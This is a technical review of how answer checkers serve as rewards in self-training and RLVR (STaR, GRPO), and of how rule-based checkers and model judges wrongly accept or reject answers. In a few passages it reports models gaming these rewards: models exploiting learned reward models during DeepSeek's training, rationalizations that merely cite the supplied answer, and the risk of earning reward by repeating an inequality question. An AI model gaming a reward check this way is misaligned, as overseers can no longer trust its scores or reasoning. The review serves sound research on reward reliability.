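# Answer checkers as the reward in self-training on rationales, and how they fail

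## Self-training on rationales and the checker's role in it

Self-training on rationales improves a language model by training it on solutions it wrote itself. The training data consists of questions, for example in arithmetic or science, each stored with a reference answer but no working. The model writes out its working for a question and then states a final answer. Researchers call this working a rationale, or sometimes a trace or a chain of thought. An answer checker, which may be a few lines of code or another language model, compares the final answer with the reference answer and accepts or rejects the solution. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the accepted solutions.

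Self-training on rationales is attractive because rationales written by people are expensive to collect, while questions with only a final answer attached are plentiful. A checker lets a developer train on those questions using rationales the model writes itself. But the checker usually looks only at the final answer, so the model learns from rationales whose reasoning was never checked.

Sampling means drawing each next token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, so repeated attempts at one question can differ. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most likely token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it gives only one distinct attempt per question. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of texts, so that those texts become more probable.

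### The STaR loop

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the Self-Taught Reasoner, the procedure that later work builds on. The procedure starts with a pretrained model M, a dataset of questions x with reference answers y, and about ten worked examples that include rationales. One round goes as follows.

1. The current model receives the worked examples followed by a question, and writes a rationale r̂ and a final answer ŷ. Decoding is greedy, so each question gets one attempt.
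2. The checker compares ŷ with y.
3. Where the two match, the question, rationale and answer go into the round's training set.
4. Where they differ, the model tries again with the reference answer supplied as a hint. If its new final answer matches, the new rationale joins the training set too, with the hint removed from the question.
5. The developer fine-tunes the original model M, not the latest one, on the combined set.
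6. The fine-tuned model writes the solutions for the next round, and the loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

Restarting from M in step 5 guards against overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples at the expense of learning anything more general. It also means that only data carries over from one round's model to the next.

Step 4, called rationalization, gives the model the correct answer and has it write a rationale that leads there. Without this step, the loop eventually stops improving, because questions the model cannot solve add nothing to its training. In one of the prompts, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the option "grocery cart" is marked "CORRECT". Ordinary generation draws a rationale from p(r | x), the distribution given the question, while rationalization draws from p(r | x, y), the distribution given the question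 and its answer, where useful rationales may be easier to find. With rationalization, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, rationalization supplied solutions for only 0.5% of the training questions and barely changed the result.

The checker is a much weaker test of reasoning in step 4 than in step 2, because a model that has seen the answer can pass by copying it, whatever it writes in between. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) reports this from a STaR-type loop in which the model often wrote little more than that the answer was provided and must therefore be right. The paper addressed this with a more detailed prompt and a language model as judge, which kept only rationalizations that read like independent analysis. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues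 (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, saw a substantial rise in right answers with wrong reasoning when they tried rationalization, and left it out. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, turned it off for mathematics because it lowered performance. Other work still includes it, such as the version of STaR that *EpiCaR* (2026) uses as a baseline.

Keeping a rationale because its answer matched assumes, as Zelikman and colleagues state, that rationales ending in a correct answer are better than those that do not. This is a claim about averages, and how far it holds depends on how easily bad reasoning can reach a right answer. A slip in long addition nearly always spoils the sum, but a blind guess on a five-way multiple-choice question is right one time in five. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 such questions correctly through sound reasoning and guesses on the rest. The checker accepts the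 50 sound rationales and about 10 guesses, so about one in six accepted rationales is unsound. With yes-or-no questions, it accepts about 25 guesses, and the unsound share rises to one in three. Zelikman and colleagues list settings where chance success is high as a limitation and leave filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem.

### Filtering as a crude form of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. STaR fits that description. Let 1(ŷ = y) be the indicator, which equals 1 when the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 when it does not, and take it as the reward. The expected total reward over the dataset is

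J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ],

where the expectation runs over the rationales and answers that the model might produce for question i. To raise J, training needs its gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters along which J grows fastest. The expectation is a sum of probability times reward over all possible outputs. For a given output the reward is fixed, so only the probability p varies with the parameters. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient is again an expectation:

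∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇log p(r̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ) ].

The factor ∇log p is the direction that makes this particular solution more probable. The indicator is 1 for an accepted solution, which keeps the term, and 0 for a rejected one, which removes it, just as the filter in step 3 removes rejected solutions from the training set. The rationale r̂ appears inside the logarithm but not inside the indicator, so the update reinforces every token of the rationale based only on the final answer.

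Zelikman and colleagues say their method only approximates reinforcement learning. Greedy decoding reduces the noise in the gradient estimate but narrows the range of rationales the model explores, and the method takes many gradient steps on one batch of solutions before it generates new ones. Training also never pushes down the probability of wrong solutions. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) presents the lack of negative examples as an advantage, because it gives the objective an upper bound, which keeps training stable. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) argues that filtering approximates reinforcement learning even when wrong solutions carry a reward of −1, though the argument assumes that right and wrong solutions differ only in a few localised steps.

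The 2022 STaR experiments used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, STaR reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned to answer without rationales and 73.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3 about thirty times larger. On GSM8K it reached 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers alone. By contrast, *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) starts from a 4-billion-parameter model that scores about 80.5% on GSM8K before any self-training.

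### More samples and fresher samples

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of the method as sampling plus verification. Later versions kept that core but changed most of the settings around it. Some drew several solutions per question instead of one. Singh and colleagues did this in ReST-EM, although the models in the STaR experiments had become worse when solutions were sampled at a higher temperature. Zhang draws eight solutions for each of the 7,473 training questions in GSM8K, about 59,800 in all, and a filter on the final answer keeps 46,836 of them, or 78%. Many papers call this procedure rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

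Under this recipe, the checker's verdicts also determine how often the model trains on each question. All eight solutions to an easy question can enter the training set, while perhaps none do for a hard one. Koh and colleagues counted how often one run of a STaR-type loop trained on each question over ten rounds. It used hard questions once or twice and easy ones 10 to 13 times.

Developers also differ on whether to restart from the base model in each round. Singh and colleagues do, as STaR does, and report that this matches continued training on the target task and transfers much better to other tasks. Zhang continues from the previous round's model, which Koh and colleagues call accumulating. Under accumulation, anything the model learned from a wrongly accepted solution stays in its parameters. After a restart, the model relearns the error only if the checker accepts it again into the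 new training data.

The solutions used for training can come from the frozen starting model or from the current version of the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares fine-tuning on accepted solutions from each. The two methods do about equally well early on, when the models still resemble each other, but later the current model's solutions give clearly better results. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) points out that the checker may reject many of the frozen model's solutions, and that the model in training can overfit to a finite pool of solutions.

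### RLVR and the GRPO advantage

The most widely used form of this training now draws new samples as the model changes and uses the checker's verdict on each one directly as a reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly took its rewards from a reward model, a network that learns to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward (10 in those experiments) for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also used rule-based rewards. For mathematics, the model has to put its final answer in a specified format, such as a box, so that a rule can find and check it, and a separate reward covers the format. DeepSeek, the company behind that model, avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen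 models exploit them during large-scale training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, RLVR now underlies most open reasoning models. Filtering is still used, though. Koh and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, both include a STaR stage in their training.

A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The original version scored solutions with a learned reward model. Recent work such as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if not. For each question the model samples a group of G solutions, the checker gives them rewards R₁ to R_G, and each solution receives an advantage:

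Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can move a token's probability, and usually penalises drift from a fixed reference model.

For example, a model might sample a group of four solutions to a question asking how many pens there are in 9 boxes of 5. The reference answer is 45, and the solutions end in 45, 45, 50 and 14. A working checker gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 if one divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

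If only one of the four solutions had been right, the rewards would have been 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct solution would receive an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If the checker accepts or rejects all four solutions, every reward equals the mean and the group produces no gradient. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on how a solution compares with the others sampled for the same question. One verdict therefore changes the weight of every solution in the group.

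*DeepSeekMath* describes fine-tuning, filtering and GRPO with a single formula, in which each method has a different coefficient on ∇log p. In ordinary fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every text. In filtering, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In GRPO, it can be positive or negative. The paper also notes that all these methods largely treat the reward signal as reliable, although nobody can ensure that it always is.

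### Two standards and three kinds of error

Whether a checker's verdict is wrong depends on what the checker is for. A developer may want it to accept every solution with a right answer and no others, or may also require valid reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured answer errors and reasoning errors separately on GSM8K. Their final-answer error rate is the share of problems on which the model gives a wrong final answer. Their trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step in the model's solution.

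Models with similar final-answer error rates can have different trace error rates. A 70-billion-parameter model trained as in STaR, using final-answer correctness and a few worked examples, had a final-answer error rate of 23.5%, compared with 22.3% for the same base model fine-tuned on human-written solutions. Their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%, respectively. The size of that gap is uncertain because annotators disagreed often enough that the plausible ranges overlap (8% to 32% and 5% to 18%).

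If a right answer is the standard, a checker can fail in two ways, and the pens question illustrates both.

A false negative is a correct final answer that the checker rejects. For example, a checker that compares strings character by character rejects "45.0" when the reference answer is "45". Filtering then only loses a good solution, but GRPO trains the model to make that solution less probable. If the checker wrongly rejects the second solution in the group above, the rewards change from 1, 1, 0, 0 to 1, 0, 0, 0, and that solution's advantage drops from +1 to −0.58.

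A false positive is an incorrect final answer that the checker accepts. For example, if the correct answer is 45 and the model answers "450", a checker that searches the answer for the string "45" will accept it. The wrong solution then enters the fine-tuning data or earns the full reward.

Gupta and Joshi define the false-negative rate as the probability of rejection given a correct answer, and the false-positive rate as the probability of acceptance given an incorrect one. Neither rate alone gives the share of incorrect answers in the training set, because that share also depends on how often the model is right. A checker can therefore be harmful on hard questions even if it is nearly harmless on easy ones. Suppose a checker has a false-positive rate of 2% and never rejects a correct answer. Out of 1,000 solutions from a model that is right 10% of the time, it accepts 100 correct answers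 and 18 incorrect ones, so about 15% of the accepted set is wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, the checker accepts 900 correct answers and 2 incorrect ones, so about 0.2% is wrong.

A flawed-but-correct rationale has the right final answer even though its reasoning is invalid, missing or irrelevant. In an example from Zhang, the working includes the step 9 × 5 = 50, but the solution still ends with the correct answer, 45. An answer checker accepts this solution, which is the right verdict on the answer but a mistake if the goal is valid reasoning.

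Singh and colleagues and Koh and colleagues both use "false positive" for solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Gupta and Joshi note that the term fits these solutions only if the designer meant the reward to reflect valid reasoning. A published false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the paper required valid reasoning or only a correct final answer. Better extraction and comparison of answers can keep a checker from rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones, but they can't catch the step 9 × 5 = 50, because a program that compares only final answers doesn't check the steps.

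## How rule-based checkers read and compare answers

A rule-based checker uses hand-written rules to find the final answer in the model's text, tidy the notation, convert the result into a mathematical expression and test whether that expression equals the reference answer. A fault at any step can make the checker reject a correct answer, and some faults make it accept a wrong one.

Mathematical datasets often store answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language for formulas. If the answer to a probability question is one half, the dataset may store it as `\frac{1}{2}`, while the model's solution ends "The probability is therefore `\boxed{0.5}`." The command `\boxed` draws a frame around its contents, and many models learn in training to mark their final answer with it.

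### Finding the final answer

The checker must first find the final answer in the text. It may look for a box, a marker such as "Answer:", or the last number. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used open-source checker, tries a list of search patterns, from the most specific to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the program starts with the last match. It returns the first match it can convert into an expression.

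In the example, a checker that looks for boxes extracts 0.5, while one that looks only for "Answer:" finds nothing and rejects the solution. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) used three checkers to score the same 4,000 solutions by the model Qwen3-8B, eight for each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. The first searched the last 300 characters for "Answer:", compared strings, and accepted 18.55% of the solutions. The second also looked for a box and accepted 78.15%. The third, Math-Verify, compared answers algebraically and accepted 96.35%. The prompt had asked for an "Answer:" line, but the model had learned to box its answers and often left the line out.

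A model's format can also change during training. After 100 steps of training meant to shorten its solutions, the same model wrote plainer notation and more "Answer:" lines. Its score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the first checker but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under Math-Verify. Math-Verify could not extract an unboxed answer such as a person's name. A second search for "Answer:" lines recovered 3.23 points, so most of the apparent decline came from failed extraction.

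The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, once required solutions to end with a fixed sentence beginning "Final answer is". A solution that ended with "So it's" and the correct fraction got no credit. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that re-scoring all 3,751 submitted models on the ranking's 1,324 hard mathematics problems raised scores by 4.66 points on average and almost tripled those of DeepSeek's models, which usually box their answers.

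Some of these losses come from comparing answers rather than extracting them. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) separated the two sources for 36 models, using as its standard a large language model's verdicts, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, a rule-based checker underestimated the accuracy of Llama-3 70B by 30.4 points, 29.0 of which came from solutions where it could not find an answer in the requested format. It underestimated Gemma-3 27B by 10.8 points, 9.7 of which came from comparing answers it had found.

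### Cleaning and parsing

Next, the checker removes differences in notation that do not affect the value, such as extra spaces, dollar signs around a formula, or `\dfrac`, which prints a larger fraction than `\frac`. Each difference needs its own rule. Without a rule for a trailing full stop, `\frac{1}{2}.` and `\frac{1}{2}` remain different strings.

Units are harder to handle because they sometimes matter. Math-Verify reads "10 cm" as 10, which is harmless if the question asks for centimetres, but a checker that always drops units would also accept 10 metres. *AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a narrower rule. If a question asks for a torque in newton metres and the reference answer is "6.79Nm", the rule accepts a bare 6.79 because the question already specifies the unit. The rule abstains if the solution gives an unsupported unit or several final numbers.

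The checker then parses the cleaned string into a structured expression that a program can calculate with. Most checkers use SymPy, a Python algebra library. The leaderboard's old parser failed on interval unions, matrices and "100%", and it read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as the number 0. That last fault can make a checker accept wrong answers as well as reject correct ones, because a wrong equation will match the right one if the parser reduces both to 0.

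Some strictness is deliberate. Math-Verify can repair malformed LaTeX, for example by reading "frac13" as 1/3. Hugging Face recommends turning the repair off when the verdict is used as a reward, so that the model learns to write valid LaTeX. With repair off, a mathematically correct solution can lose its reward because its LaTeX is malformed.

### Testing equality

The simplest test compares the answer and the reference as strings, so it rejects 0.5 when the reference is `\frac{1}{2}`. A numeric test calculates both values and accepts 0.5. It also accepts an unreduced fraction, such as 12/36 when the reference is 1/3.

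Answers that contain variables need a symbolic test. The program subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero, which is how it matches (x − 1)² with x² − 2x + 1. The same method matches 2√2 with √8. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* attributes the 18.2-point difference between its second and third checkers to this kind of comparison.

Simplification can be slow, and it sometimes fails to show that two equal expressions are equal. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) checks equations while a model is still writing its rationale. Instead of simplifying, it substitutes sample values for the variables and compares the resulting numbers. Agreement at those values is strong evidence that the expressions are equal, but not proof.

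Sets need their own rules because {1, 4} and {4, 1} are the same set but different strings. Math-Verify compares sets element by element, and it can recognise that the union of {1, 3} and {2, 4} is {1, 2, 3, 4}. If the reference answer is the inequality 1 < x < 2, Math-Verify accepts the interval (1, 2), but by default it does not accept the inequality when the reference is the interval. This default rejects some correct answers, but Hugging Face explains that without it, a model asked to solve an inequality could earn the reward by repeating the question.

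The tests a checker runs can depend on details a developer never sees. The reward function for the MATH dataset in TorchRL, a reinforcement learning library from PyTorch, compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed and as plain strings if not. The same training script can therefore give different rewards on two computers. Developers also copy code from other checkers. The checker in AReaL, a training system from inclusionAI, is largely a copy of the code released with MATH, with parts from four other projects.

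### When the checker returns no verdict

A checker can also fail to reach a verdict, either because the parser crashes on notation it cannot read or because a simplification runs until a time limit stops it. The checker in *Catch It Where It Happens* distinguishes four outcomes: the equation holds, the equation fails, the program cannot evaluate it, or time runs out. It interrupts the model only when an equation fails.

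RLVR needs a reward for every solution. If the training code assigns 0 when the checker returns no verdict, a correct answer that crashes the parser has the same effect as a false negative. The problem may lie in the surrounding software rather than the mathematics. For example, Math-Verify's time limit relies on a system signal that works only in a program's main thread. The limit did not work in verl, a library for reinforcement learning on language models, because the reward code there runs outside the main thread. A proposed fix runs each check in a separate process and stops waiting after 30 seconds.

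Internal errors are also easy to miss. According to Hugging Face's *Releases* page for Math-Verify, version 0.8.0 added an option to pass these errors to the program that called the checker. Without that option, the library records them only in its debugging log, so an apparent rejection may be a failure inside the checker.

### Xin's audit of four configurations

Measuring a checker's false negatives normally requires someone to decide which rejected answers were correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by rewriting reference answers in ways whose effect on the value is known. Some rewrites keep the value the same, such as adding a full stop or multiplying the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number, so if the checker rejects the result, that is a false negative. Other rewrites change the value, for example by adding 1, so any acceptance is a false positive.

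Xin applied 43 rewrites, in 14 categories, to 4,990 reference answers, 2,990 from existing datasets and 2,000 synthetic. The synthetic answers were included because forms such as sets and intervals were rare in the datasets. Four checker configurations produced 307,420 verdicts in all. Two were Math-Verify with different extractors, one for LaTeX and one for plain expressions such as 1/2. The third was the string comparison used in the DeepSeekMath line of work. The fourth was a cascade that compares strings, then numbers with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, then symbolic expressions. The table covers only the rewrites that preserve the value and that each checker, in Xin's judgement, claims to handle.

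| Configuration | Equivalent answers accepted | Inputs that got a verdict | Accepted, without synthetic answers | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 95.2% | 100% | 87.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 88.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 84.1% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 57.5% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

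The acceptance rates span about 41 points. They are based on different numbers of rewrites, from 22,953 to 31,266, although Xin describes the rates as results on identical inputs. The numbers differ because each checker is said to handle different forms. String comparison has the highest rate partly because it rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, and these rejections don't count against it. Without the synthetic answers, the spread narrows to about 31 points, and the cascade has a slightly higher rate than string comparison.

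The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer that it judged. All its failures were crashes or timeouts, and it failed this way on all 634 rewritten sets and all 2,062 unreduced fractions. If Xin had counted a missing verdict as a rejection, the cascade would also have appeared to reject wrong answers that it never judged. The two Math-Verify configurations always returned a verdict, though some of their rejections may have come from internal errors that the library only logs.

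Switching Math-Verify between its LaTeX and plain-expression extractors changed the verdict on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs of equivalent answers. Some of these pairs use forms that the plain-expression extractor is not meant to handle. Xin calls the LaTeX extractor the library's default, but Hugging Face gives the default as both extractors together, so each configuration tested is narrower than the documented default.

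Whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures. Adding a full stop or a line break after `\frac{1}{2}` made both Math-Verify configurations reject it. Xin concludes that basic string cleaning matters more than the harder task of parsing LaTeX. However, the 93.0% depends heavily on the mix of tests, since about half of the rewrites for that configuration (15,704 of 31,266) concern whitespace and punctuation. The configuration rejected 37.2% of those and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, so it handled sets no better. The results may also depend on how the strings were passed to the library, because Math-Verify extracts LaTeX only from inside a formula marker, such as a pair of dollar signs, and Xin does not say whether the test strings had one.

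### How a tolerance accepts 10,001 for 10,000

The audit also found a false positive in the cascade. A numeric test has to allow for rounding, and a relative tolerance ε does so by accepting an answer a for a reference answer b whenever

|a − b| ≤ ε · |b|.

The cascade permits an error of up to ε = 10⁻⁴ times the reference answer. For a reference answer of 45, the permitted error is 0.0045, so the cascade rejects 46. For 10,000, it is 1, so the cascade accepts 10,001. For one million, it is 100. An answer that is too large by one therefore passes whenever the reference answer is at least 1/ε, or 10,000.

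The test results match this calculation. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. Its false-positive rate on these tests, 16.0%, is therefore the share of reference answers that were at least 10,000 (206 of 1,287). The rate would be zero on a dataset of small whole numbers and could approach 100% on one of large sums of money. The other three configurations rejected every off-by-one answer.

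This error is systematic, meaning that it depends on a property of the question or solution and not on chance, so sampling more solutions does not average it away. For example, a model that gets the last digit of a large product wrong receives the full reward every time.

A smaller tolerance fixes this case but rejects some correctly rounded answers. HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution* documents a checker with a default relative tolerance of 10⁻⁹, though it allows 10⁻³ for percentages. At 10⁻⁹, the checker accepts an answer that is off by one only when the reference answer is about a billion or more, but it also rejects 0.66667 for 2/3, which 10⁻⁴ accepts. Requiring an exact match whenever the reference answer is a whole number would catch the off-by-one error without affecting rounded decimals.

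### TinyV and the answers that checkers reject in practice

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked for false negatives among answers that a model had written. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write four solutions to each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. They then ran Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, and kept the 226,000 solutions that contained a boxed answer but failed the check. Two larger language models judged each of these again. Both called 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct, and only these counted as false negatives. A manual review of 200 of these false negatives found one mistake. The review did not measure how many correct answers the two models had missed.

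The paper's abstract presents the 38% as a share of all the model's responses, but the body makes clear that it is a share of the rejected ones, as Gupta and Joshi also report. The model produced four solutions to each of 250,000 problems, or a million responses, so false negatives were under 9% of the total. The 38.5% is also not the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. If Prime Verifier correctly accepted nearly all the other responses, that rate was roughly 10%.

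The most common cause of false negatives was ordinary language in one of the two answers. For example, the reference answer was "Any odd number of participants" and the model wrote "odd". Formatting was the second most common cause and notation the third, as when the model writes k < −5 for the interval (−∞, −5). Whether a rejection is an error can be debatable. One of the examples of false negatives is an answer of 1.3% where the reference answer is 1.27%.

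TinyV, the remedy the paper is named after, is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained to recognise such cases. It checks only solutions that Prime Verifier has rejected, and can overturn the rejection. This limits the added training time to about 6%. But TinyV can't correct wrong answers that Prime Verifier has accepted, and any rejection it overturns by mistake creates a new false positive.

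Xu and colleagues tested TinyV in GRPO training on 5,000 difficult questions chosen because they had produced false negatives. Early in a similar run with Prime Verifier alone, the checker rejected every solution to 50% of the questions, while the two language models rejected every solution to only 35%. GRPO gets no gradient from a question whose solutions all fail, so the checker's errors kept the model from learning from many questions it could sometimes solve.

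| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | 62.65% | 69.08% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% | 79.80% | 80.80% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | 48.19% | 53.01% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.65% | 32.40% | 38.04% | 37.00% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% | 57.17% | 59.97% |

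Most of the gain is on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues assembled from cases where Prime Verifier rejects correct answers. Across the other three sets, the average gain is about 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These figures may understate the benefit because Prime Verifier graded those sets. Training with TinyV does less to discourage formats that Prime Verifier rejects, and the model loses marks when it uses them. However, the training questions were unusually prone to false negatives, so the effect would probably be smaller with an ordinary dataset.

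The paper also offers a proof that false negatives slow learning, measured by how far the model's output distribution moves in one step. The proof assumes that the success rate under correct rewards rises at every step but never doubles. It also assumes, without saying so, that the gap in success rate between the two training runs stays the same from one step to the next. The experiments are better evidence for the claim.

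### Why constructed and natural error rates differ

Xin's figures imply that Math-Verify rejects between 20% and 46% of the correct answers in the audit, depending on the extractor. These rates don't estimate how often it rejects a model's correct answers, because the audit counts every rewrite equally, whereas a model uses some forms constantly and others never. For instance, a model usually puts a full stop after the box, so extraction removes it before the comparison. The audit also contains little of the ordinary language that was the main cause of false negatives in TinyV, and it tests isolated answers, which leaves out most of the difficulty of finding an answer in a long solution.

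Xin nevertheless calls the audit's rates a lower bound on the rates from real outputs, and compares them with published false-negative rates "near 38%". The bound does not hold in general, since one audited configuration rejects 46% of equivalent answers. The 38% figure is also doubtful. Xin attributes it to work by Cai and colleagues, but Gupta and Joshi give a false-negative rate of 10.4% on MATH-500 for that work. The 38% figure matches TinyV's share of rejected responses, which is a different quantity.

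The share of correct answers that checkers reject also varies widely on real model outputs. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more when a stronger model wrote them. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on answers to the HardVerify-Math questions, where rejections are common by design. The first checker accepted 10.1% of the correct answers. The second, which used Math-Verify's own functions, accepted 38.6%, and the third, which used verl's module of the same name, accepted 68.4%. Configuration therefore affects acceptance of real answers as well as constructed ones.

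The type of answer also affects how reliable a rule-based checker is. The one that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested agreed with their standard on 94.4% of solutions to GSM8K, where the answers are mostly plain numbers, but on only 73.3% of solutions to MATH, where many are expressions.

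## Language models as answer checkers

Developers use language models, called model judges, to check answers that hand-written rules handle badly. One problem in *From Accuracy to Robustness* asks how many times the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross inside it. The reference answer is the binomial coefficient C(n, 4). The model gave the equivalent answer n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, but a rule-based checker rejected it. In another problem, the checker rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4.

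Such cases are more common outside mathematics. A chemistry answer may be "NaCl" or "sodium chloride", and a history answer may be a whole sentence. *General-Reasoner*, which extends RLVR from mathematics and code to questions from many fields, gives this variety of formats as its reason for using a model judge.

### What a judge receives and returns

The simplest judge is an existing model prompted to decide whether two answers are equivalent. *From Accuracy to Robustness* gave such untrained judges only the reference answer and the extracted final answer, leaving out the question to keep them from overthinking. But some answers can't be compared without the question. For example, "odd" may or may not match "Any odd number of participants", depending on the question. The paper's specially trained judges received the question as well.

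*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives its judge the question, the reference answer and the entire solution. The judge finds the final answer itself, which removes the separate extraction step that causes many false negatives in rule-based checkers. However, anything in the solution can then influence the verdict.

Chen and colleagues built xVerify by fine-tuning 14 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to return only "Correct" or "Incorrect". The training set had 43,204 examples based on solutions by 15 models. GPT-4o labelled the original solutions twice, and people checked the harder mathematics and the cases where the two labels differed. The team also added answers rewritten in equivalent forms, such as "Two thousand seven hundred" for 2700. Human annotators followed rules for cases where correctness is a matter of definition. For example, they marked a multiple-choice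 solution incorrect if it gave the right letter but the text of a wrong option, although a rule that checks only the letter would accept it.

Other judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. This can help with a conversion such as degrees to radians, but it makes each check slower and more expensive. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, written reasoning raised its accuracy from 96.39% to 96.95% on one test set. On another, drawn from datasets that xVerify had not trained on, it lowered accuracy from 96.18% to 95.92%. Written reasoning also raised the cost of judging the first set from $13.09 to $20.15.

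Cost matters more in training than in evaluation because RLVR requires judging so many answers. GPT-4o, when judging without written reasoning, cost $0.66 per 200 mathematics answers. One training step in *From Accuracy to Robustness* produces 8,192 solutions, which would cost about $27 to judge at that price, and a run lasts hundreds of steps. Developers therefore tend to use small judges that run on their own hardware. The smallest xVerify model took about 40 seconds to judge 200 answers.

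### Rules and judges on the same answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested both kinds of checker on solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. On a sample of 1,000 solutions, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The paper reports precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers the checker accepts (100% minus the false-negative rate).

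The table gives the recall of three rule-based checkers on solutions by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Rule-based checker | Mathematics, average of four datasets | Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl's string comparison | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 93% | 88% | 47% |

The three rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer: their precision was at least 99% on mathematics and 98% on science. They rejected correct answers more often. The paper's headline figure is that rules reject 14% of correct mathematics answers, but this matches only verl's checker, and the other two rejected 7% to 8%. On science questions, even the best of the three rejected 42% of correct answers.

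Model judges in the paper then checked the mathematics solutions that Math-Verify had rejected. About 17% of these solutions were correct. Untrained judges with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters accepted 49% to 59% of the correct solutions, with a precision of 66% to 84%. The best of the trained judges, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from *General-Reasoner*, accepted 86% of the correct solutions, with a precision of 90%.

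When judges checked every solution without help from rules, those that hadn't been trained for the task had little or no advantage over Math-Verify. Their recall ranged from 76% to 94%, compared with 93% for Math-Verify. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model had the lowest recall, and the paper suggests that small models overthink simple comparisons. Trained judges reached 91% to 97%. These figures may overstate the recall of xVerify and the paper's own judge, because both were trained on verdicts from GPT-4o, whose verdicts were also the standard in this test.

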